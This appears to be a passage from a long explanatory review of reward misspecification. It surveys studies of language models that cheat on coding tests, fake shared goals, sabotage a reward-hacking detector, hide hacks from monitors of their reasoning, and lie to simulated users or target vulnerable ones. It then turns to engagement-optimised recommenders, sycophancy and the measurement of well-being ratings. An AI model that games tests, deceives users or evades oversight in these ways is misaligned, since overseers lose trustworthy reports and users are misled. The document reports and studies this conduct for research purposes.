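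METR was evaluating a finished model, so it gave no reward for this behaviour. The natural explanation is that similar behaviour had earned reward in training and o3 carried it over. If so, o3 learned what people wanted but also learned to do something else, and a clearer description of the goal would not have been enough to prevent that.

### What else a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported an experiment on whether learning to cheat on tests affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. They took a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing tasks they knew a model could exploit.

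The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Its average score on six tests of harmful or deceptive behaviour rose at about the time successful cheating passed 2% of attempts. None of these tests rewarded cheating on code. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, the model reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims. When given an ordinary programming job on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

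Two comparisons suggest that the cheating itself caused the misbehaviour. The documents alone did not make the model misbehave, and the scores on the six tests did not rise when the researchers trained on the same tasks with a penalty for cheating.

In a third comparison, the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It still cheated in nearly every attempt, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same reward and much the same cheating had therefore produced very different models. This supports the argument that a reward function can't be judged apart from the learner, because what a model learns from a reward also depends on how the model interprets the behaviour that earned the reward.

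The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked vulnerable tasks. Other models may also respond differently. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, where getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The EleutherAI researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of cheating.

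### Whether models follow the grader

An agent can earn high reward without trying to. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether language models are trying to earn it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reasoned that if a model is trying to please its grader, changing its beliefs about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour.

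The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented a claim about what the grader rewards as fact. They didn't simply tell the model because it might not have believed them, or might have recognised a test. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain style of code might also infer that users like that style, and adopt it for their sake. To rule out this explanation, the researchers made the documents describe a conflict, in which the grader rewarded one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped.

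Højmark and colleagues compared two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a version of o3 that had no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
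| late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the last column, where the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, the late checkpoint still usually kept its promise. It followed the grader whether that made it more honest or less. Without any of the documents, it broke the promise about 87% of the time.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R_1$ is how often the model uses double quotes when it believes that the grader prefers them, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when it believes the opposite, the measure is

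$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The logarithms make changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move, comparable with changes near 50%. On this scale, the gap in the promise test is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 coding evaluations also grew during training, though the amount varied between evaluations. The gap changed little when the documents set users against leadership and didn't mention the grader.

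Training changed how strongly the models' actions depended on their beliefs about the grader, but their written reasoning didn't show them thinking about it more. In the tests aimed at this behaviour, both checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so a developer who read only the reasoning could have missed the trend.

The objection that "reward is not the optimisation target" became less accurate for these checkpoints as training went on. The released o3 had further training, and the results cover mostly coding tasks, so they don't establish how much current products seek reward.

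### When cheating becomes harder to see

A developer who finds a model cheating can add a monitor, a program that reads the model's work, and subtract reward whenever it detects cheating. The penalty is then part of the reward, so it can be misspecified too. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward et al., 2026) explains that monitors make errors, so the penalty may teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

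Google studied what happens when training also acts on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. They come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, and they compare its end with its start:

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
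- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If there were 100 hacks at the start and those features track their number, there would be 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80, and the number that it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who watched only the vocabulary would think that the number of hacks had fallen by more than half, although it had risen by 26%.

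In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning had made the model stop mentioning it. That is only one comparison, but it fits METR's earlier warning that punishing detected cheating could lead models to hide it. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and repairing them. Hu and colleagues confine what the model learns from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed.

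### Lower rates in the newest models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are private, so developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For instance, one agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

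OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which also gives some of the figures below.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
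| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are hard to dismiss as noise, and they show that training capable models doesn't inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. But these figures compare rival models, not successive versions of the same one, so they don't show how much any developer has improved. Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model with its standard set-up. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

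The rates may be low because OpenAI and Anthropic now train on tests that are harder to exploit, so cheating earns less reward. They may also have rewarded honest work more directly. The tracker measures only how the finished models behave, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The models could also be cheating less visibly. An agent couldn't get a low score in a scenario like the shared store just by staying silent, because the file would still be missing, but subtler cheating might go unnoticed. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting it, and therefore plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. The count is then reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for any that the designer overlooked.

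A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. They selected that transcript, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Some of the improvement is probably real, since it would be surprising if hidden cheating and test recognition accounted for the whole gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. It is much less clear that the low rates would hold on other tasks. METR's figures for o3 differed more than fortyfold between two sets of tasks, and a model that cheats 0.8% of the time on ordinary tasks could cheat far more often on hard ones with a visible scoring program.

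### When the instructions are ambiguous

A cheating rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt described this as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The computer also had a chess engine installed. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final report.

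Hoang thought that the model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability, since OpenAI had trained it to use tools. He added a definition that did not mention engines, describing "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. The model then played five games without using the engine and lost them all.

Five games is a small sample. If the true rate of engine use with the definition were 45%, five games in a row without the engine would still happen about one time in 20. But the sample is large enough to show that the wording mattered. If the wording had made no difference, the chance that the five games without the engine would be exactly the five with the definition would be about 1 in 53,000.

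Hoang then looked for a shorter fix. He tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each and tested the best five in ten new games each. The model never used the engine with three of these versions, used it in one game with the fourth and used it in three games with the fifth. Just replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

This weakens the case that GPT-6 Astra was knowingly breaking a rule, though its failure to mention the engine leaves some doubt. The same defence is less convincing for o3, which recognised that its plan went against the user's intention and kept cheating when told not to. Labelling both cases "reward hacking" groups a misunderstanding, which better instructions can fix, with a habit that better instructions may not fix.

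Even a misunderstanding is a serious problem for someone designing a task. Brendan Long objected in a comment on Hoang's post that, before making a request, a user needs to know that the model will do what she intends. Hoang could test 41 wordings because he already knew that the loophole was a chess engine and could check whether the model had used it.

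## Observation of systems rewarded for engagement and approval

No automatic test can check whether someone is glad they spent the evening watching videos. Companies that run video sites, social networks and chat assistants therefore record clicks, watch time, star ratings and thumbs-ups as stand-ins for satisfaction.

A recommender system decides what each user sees next, usually by predicting how the user will engage with each item and ranking the items by those predictions. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and pauses of at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Many recommender systems aren't reinforcement learning agents in the strict sense, but they still maximise a proxy when they show whatever has the highest predicted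 score.

### Why engagement and satisfaction can diverge

People often act on impulse and regret it later. YouTube users told the Mozilla Foundation that they watched "guilty pleasures", fell for clickbait and clicked on videos by accident, and didn't want more of the same. A system that learns from clicks treats all of these as approval.

Another reason is that users can rate a response within seconds but may not regret it for weeks. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people trust mentors and therapists partly because they will say unwelcome things for a later benefit. A chat assistant that did the same might get a low rating at once, and its developer would rarely find out whether the advice had helped.

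The system may also change the person it is supposed to satisfy. Suppose a viewer always gives gardening videos 4 stars. She gives celebrity gossip 3 stars at first, but each gossip video raises her rating of the next one by 0.1, up to a maximum of 5. Over 100 videos, gardening earns 400 stars and gossip earns 479. A system that maximises only the next rating picks gardening, while one that maximises the total picks gossip. Planning further ahead, the natural remedy for a reward that is too short-term, therefore rewards the system for changing the viewer's taste.

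It is hard to say whether she has lost anything, since someone who learned to love opera might give the same ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that raised the concern that recommender systems shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them.

### From clicks to surveys at YouTube

YouTube has changed what its recommendation system measures several times, according to a company post about the system. By 2011 the company had learned that people often clicked on a video without really watching it. Its example is a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights and keeps finding videos of people talking about the match in their bedrooms. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its signals, and views immediately fell by 20%. By the old measure the change was a failure, but the company kept it because it believed viewers were getting more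 value.

Watch time was also flawed, because people sometimes stay up late watching videos and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". Someone who watches an hour of two-star videos and ten minutes of five-star ones has 70 minutes of watch time but only 10 minutes of valued watchtime.

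Few viewings come with a survey answer, so YouTube trained a program to predict the missing ones, which is in effect a reward model. The company tests it on real answers kept out of the training data. This measures how well the program predicts the answers of people who respond to surveys, but not how well it predicts what everyone else would have said.

Even a perfect prediction of satisfaction would not have been enough for YouTube, because some viewers are very satisfied with videos the company doesn't want to recommend, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. The company has human evaluators judge the quality of information in videos, trains another program to imitate their judgements, and demotes videos that score badly. This part of the system reflects a decision about what the company ought to recommend rather than a measurement of what viewers want.

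YouTube also still uses the older signals. One of its information sheets lists click rates and average viewing time alongside likes and surveys. The company's post gives a figure for the fall in views in 2012 but none for any rise in satisfaction.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues measured the gap between engagement and stated preferences from outside Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

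| Outcome | Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| user wanted more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| user wanted more tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
| author expressed anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| author expressed anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| author was hostile to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |

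Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-ranked feed increased time spent on the site, as intended. But users only slightly preferred its tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less. A gap of 0.18 standard deviations means that users would prefer a political tweet from the engagement-ranked feed to one from the other feed roughly 45% of the time.

The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user said she valued most. This feed contained less anger and partisanship, but almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards her own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want therefore introduced a new problem, although a version that used hostility to break ties between equally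 valued tweets largely avoided it.

The audit covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The feelings users reported may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of feed ranking on people's feelings about political opponents.

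### The case for engagement

The audit also offers some support for engagement as a measure. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, even though the chronological feed came from accounts they had chosen to follow. According to YouTube, people are on average more satisfied with videos they like or share. When the company demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, so better content and higher engagement can go together.

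Engagement data are also plentiful. YouTube's system learns from more than 80 billion signals a day, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge that platforms rarely observe stated preferences. Surveys also burden respondents, and answering questions about twenty tweets may have tired the participants in the audit. People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it, and their answers may not be a valid measure of satisfaction.

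These are good reasons to use engagement as evidence, but weaker reasons to maximise it. A ranking system shows people the highest-scoring items, where over-optimisation is most likely. Twitter's small overall gain also hid a loss on political tweets, which the company could have found only by asking users.

### The GPT-4o update

Chat assistants have a more direct signal, since users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that was trained with this signal added to a reward. The update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

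The update combined several changes, including the new reward signal and changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.8, while each of three new signals gives the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering answer 0.9. If the developer gives one new signal 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.90 to 0.82. If she adds all three at 20% each, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.86 to 0.70. Testing the new signals one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

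OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour mostly gave good results, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That test counted thumbs-ups, so it partly repeated the mistake in the reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

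OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and given more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when quantitative results look good. It still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its explanation of the episode was an early assessment, and it reported no test that removed only the new signal, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

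### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Wang and colleagues classify sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, which makes sense only if flattery earns approval and doesn't serve the person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. When users asked for advice, the models did so about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where members judge each other's conflicts. Members had judged the writer to be at fault in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

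Three experiments with 2,405 participants then compared answers that endorsed the person's actions with answers that criticised them. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. In the third, 800 people talked to a model about a real conflict from their past.

| Effect of endorsement instead of criticism | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| belief that they were in the right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
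| willingness to apologise or make amends | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher and were more willing to use the model again. Telling them that an answer came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards. For the real conflicts, the researchers heard only one side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, at least if the forum's verdicts were fair.

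### Training on simulated approval

Training a model on people's approval could teach it to give bad answers if some of those people reward them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in an early experiment with a small model, Llama-3-8B (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Other language models played the users and rated the answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained the model towards highly rated answers and away from poorly rated ones.

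In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, simulated users wanted support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

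The researchers then changed this second task so that only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from hints in their descriptions and treated nearly everyone else appropriately, so a developer who looked at average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. Suppose encouragement gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one from anybody else. Encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, while encouraging only the 2% would gain an average of 0.02. Any model that can tell the two groups apart can therefore earn more by treating them differently, however small the susceptible group is.

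Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, and that one of their four kinds of task was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people would give such ratings. The experiment shows what a model can learn from this kind of reward, but not how many people reward harmful answers.

### Ratings now and outcomes later

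Several recent studies have followed people long enough to compare their first impressions with later outcomes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral condition that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or had no sessions.

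People consistently rated the flattering version as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and felt better after using it. The researchers found no lasting benefit on their other measures. People who used the flattering version were no more open to being wrong and felt no better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, though they spent just as much time with other people and their general mood was no different. The ratings and this later outcome did diverge, but only slightly.

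In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose would therefore not remove the problem.

First impressions can also predict later ones poorly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make its replies more or less like a friend's. About 2,000 British adults then talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, so a developer who tested only first sessions would have overestimated the friendlier versions'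 lasting advantage almost threefold. Users of these versions also became increasingly sad when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

Some of this change comes from using a chatbot repeatedly. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect than personalised answers on how useful and close the model seemed. A rating therefore depends partly on how long someone has been using the system.

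Ratings and outcomes can also agree. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup were more willing to recommend it (7.92 out of 10) than people who only answered a survey in an app (5.80). The study also found a sustained reduction in distress after one session with the chatbot. A developer who treated high approval alone as a sign of harm would therefore reject some answers that help.

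### How often ratings and welfare diverge

The experiments can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose situations in which it was likely. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, picked cases in which someone was considering or had done something unwise. Observing ordinary use avoids this bias but makes causes harder to identify. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, but people chose for themselves whether to use them, and those whose lives were already getting worse may have been more likely to continue.

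Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?*. They used an automatic classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that users might be led into false beliefs, or into judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

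One analysis covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of harm received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. In the few conversations where the text suggested that harm had actually happened, the ratings depended on whether the user had noticed it. Users who had sent a message written by the model and regretted it gave fewer thumbs-ups than average. Users who had adopted a false belief gave more, and most of them still held it. Developers can therefore use thumbs-downs to detect harm that users recognise, but not false beliefs that leave users satisfied.

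Developers can reduce this bias before it reaches the model. Anthropic trained one of its reward models to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among up to 32 answers to risky prompts, choosing from more answers did not make harmful ones much more or less common.

The figure of one in 1,000 covers only severe risks that are visible in a single conversation, so it would leave out a slight decline in someone's satisfaction with her friends. It also includes conversations that did no harm, and people who press a rating button may not be typical users. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ratings are misleading. Researchers have identified cases in which ratings and later welfare diverge, but nobody knows the overall rate or the total harm.

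Finding out would require following a random sample of ordinary users for weeks or months, and using the results as a reward would be even harder. By a standard calculation, a researcher needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. That study would compare only two versions of a model, whereas training requires a score for each of many thousands of answers. If a user has 40 conversations in a month and reports feeling worse at the end, researchers can't tell from that report which conversation was responsible.

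Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and it leads developers back to immediate signals. They propose that companies offer an optional version of their assistants, trained and tested on delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. To build one, a company would need to measure those outcomes, often by asking people how their lives are going.

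## Survey evidence on measuring satisfaction and achievement

If someone rates her life 7 out of 10, an algorithm can maximise that number, but whether she would benefit depends on what it measures. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) set out the assumptions behind training language models on people's judgements, including that "any and all preferences and goals can be quantified and measured". They trace this idea to thinkers such as Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who argued that everything in life could be weighed. Researchers have rarely settled the theoretical debate about it, and each field has instead agreed on its own methods.

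### What a reward needs from a rating

An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the differences between them, like the finishing places in a race. A cardinal scale also measures the size of those differences. For example, warming a room from 10 to 15 °C is the same change as warming it from 20 to 25 °C.

An ordinal scale is enough for an agent that only has to pick the best of several certain outcomes. But a return is a sum, and an expected return is an average, so an agent that maximises return also relies on differences. To choose between a certain 6 and a coin toss between 4 and 9, it must know whether the step from 4 to 6 matters less than the step from 6 to 9. It needs differences to mean the same all along the scale, at different times and, if it serves many users, from one person to the next. (The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions give one person's preferences a cardinal scale,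 but that scale describes what she would choose, which may differ from how satisfied she would feel.)

The zero point of the scale also matters if the agent can affect how long something lasts or how often it happens. Suppose a chat assistant is rewarded after each session with the user's rating from 0 to 10. Ten sessions rated 3 give more total reward than two rated 10, so the assistant gets more reward by keeping the user coming back for mediocre conversations. That is good for the user only if a session rated 3 is better than no session.

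Much can depend on the spacing between ratings. Suppose a company tests two versions of a product and asks users to rate their satisfaction as 1, 2 or 3. Everyone in group A answers 2. In group B, 60% answer 1 and 40% answer 3.

| Value of the top answer | Average, group A | Average, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

All three rows agree with the users' answers, because the top answer is always worth the most. If the scale is only ordinal, nothing in the data favours one row over another, and the company can't say which group is more satisfied on average.

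### Why rankings of average happiness can reverse

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that most comparisons of average happiness have this problem. Their argument assumes that happiness varies continuously, and it applies even if everyone answers carefully and uses the scale in the same way, for example by answering "very happy" whenever their happiness is above a certain level.

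Researchers commonly assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and use the survey answers to calculate each curve's average and standard deviation. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, the shares answering "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" are 20%, 60% and 20% in group A, and 19%, 53% and 28% in group B. If the two boundaries between answers are at 0 and 1, group A has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Group B has both a higher average (0.60) and a higher standard deviation (0.68).

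Group B therefore has more very happy people and also more extremely unhappy ones. A different scale can give the unhappy ones more weight. Replace each person's happiness $X$ with $-e^{-cX}$, where $c$ is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the differences among unhappy people, and a larger $c$ stretches them more. For a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is

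$$-e^{-c\mu + \frac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2}$$

A higher $\mu$ raises this average and a higher $\sigma$ lowers it. With the numbers above, group A overtakes group B once $c$ exceeds about 1.75. Bond and Lang regard values of $c$ up to 2 as plausible, because happiness would then be no more skewed than income. Unless the two standard deviations are equal, some transformation reverses the ranking.

They applied such transformations to nine well-known findings. When they modelled happiness with bell curves, Mexico had the highest average of 57 countries and Ghana the fourth highest. When they stretched the unhappy end of the scale with $c = 2$, Mexico fell to 20th and Ghana to 55th. When they stretched the happy end by the same amount, Ghana came first. The only finding that held under every plausible transformation was that married people are happier than people who have never married.

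Bond and Lang think researchers might agree on reasonable limits to the transformations, such as assuming that unhappiness varies more than happiness, so they don't conclude that the surveys are worthless. Without some such limit, a designer who rewards an agent for average happiness has chosen one scale among many that fit the answers equally well.

### How evenly people space their answers

Evidence about how people use rating scales could provide limits. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close ratings are to being cardinal, rather than just whether they are ordinal or cardinal.

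One way to test satisfaction ratings is to see whether they predict what people do next. Bodily signals would be a weaker test, since researchers learn which signals accompany happiness by asking people how happy they are. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether satisfaction with a home, partner, job or health predicted moving out, separating, changing jobs or going into hospital a year later. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social facts about the person, including income, education and family size. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the rating accounted for 9.1% of the variation and the other facts for 8.9%.

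The chance of leaving also fell by a roughly equal amount with each extra point of satisfaction. We would expect this if the points were equally spaced, but it doesn't prove that they are. If the top steps of the scale represented larger increases in satisfaction than the bottom ones, but each further increase in satisfaction did less to stop people leaving, the two effects could cancel out and produce the same straight line, and Kaiser and Oswald observed only the combined effect.

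Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people about the spacing directly. In a survey from April 2026, American and British adults rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then saw a slider for each number, in random positions along a line, and moved the sliders until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers. The researchers summarised the result as

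$$C = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{largest possible standard deviation}}$$

The index $C$ is 0 if all the gaps are equal, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average was 0.174 among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks. On a 0 to 10 scale, the gaps would be this uneven if one were about three times as large as each of the other nine. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their real height, mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17.

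This rules out the more extreme transformations. In the example with groups A and B, making the top answer worth 10 corresponds to an index of 0.78, far above the survey average. Making it worth 3.5, which produces a tie, corresponds to 0.20. Kaiser and Lepinteur treat 0.15 to 0.20 as the plausible range, so group A stays ahead within that range until the upper end, where the two groups tie.

Researchers recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% could change sign if any order-preserving transformation of the response scale was allowed, but only 25% if the transformation had to be plausible. The papers' statistically significant main results almost never changed sign under a plausible transformation. Surveys can therefore usually show whether something makes people more or less satisfied.

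Estimates of trade-offs were much less reliable. If the gaps are equal, American data suggest that unemployment lowers well-being by as much as an extra $226,000 a year would raise it for someone on the median income. With an index of 0.20, the figure could be from $186,000 to $312,000. Across nine papers, the average ratio between the effects of unemployment and income varied from about 2 to 5 within the plausible range. This is a serious problem for reward design, because an error of this size in the penalty for a spill could change which route the coffee robot takes.

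### When people use the scale differently

Even if everyone spaced the numbers evenly, two equally satisfied people could give different answers, such as 70 and 80. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed correcting for this with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people. Each respondent rates her own life and the same set of vignettes. If she rates the imaginary people higher than most respondents do, researchers conclude that she rates generously and lower her rating of her own life.

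The correction requires people to judge the vignettes by the same standard as their own lives, and everyone to understand each vignette in the same way. Bond and Lang doubt that the second condition holds, because people want different things from life. Someone who hates her job may also imagine that the person in the vignette hates his.

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) supplemented vignettes about imaginary lives with questions such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 3,358 online workers, people who gave high numbers or used a wide range when rating the circles and vignettes tended to do the same when rating their own well-being. Two numbers described each person's use of the scale fairly well, one for how far their answers were shifted up or down and one for how much they were stretched.

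Differences in how much of the scale people use matter most when an agent adds up several people's ratings. Suppose a thermostat serves two housemates, and warming the house raises the first's rating by 30 points and lowers the second's by 15, so the total goes up. If the first housemate uses three times as many points as the second for the same change in satisfaction, her gain is worth only 10 of the second's points. That is less than the 15 points the second loses, so the house should stay cool.

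Benjamin and colleagues estimated that general habits of this kind account for about three-fifths of the differences in how people use scales. Correcting for them barely changed how life satisfaction related to age, income and similar characteristics, but it changed several results for anxiety. The sample was not representative. The other two-fifths of the differences depend on the subject of the question, so questions about circles can't correct for them. The method also assumes that people answer honestly. If the housemates knew that the thermostat followed their ratings, each could more often get the temperature she wanted by answering 0 or 100.

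### Comparing how strongly people feel

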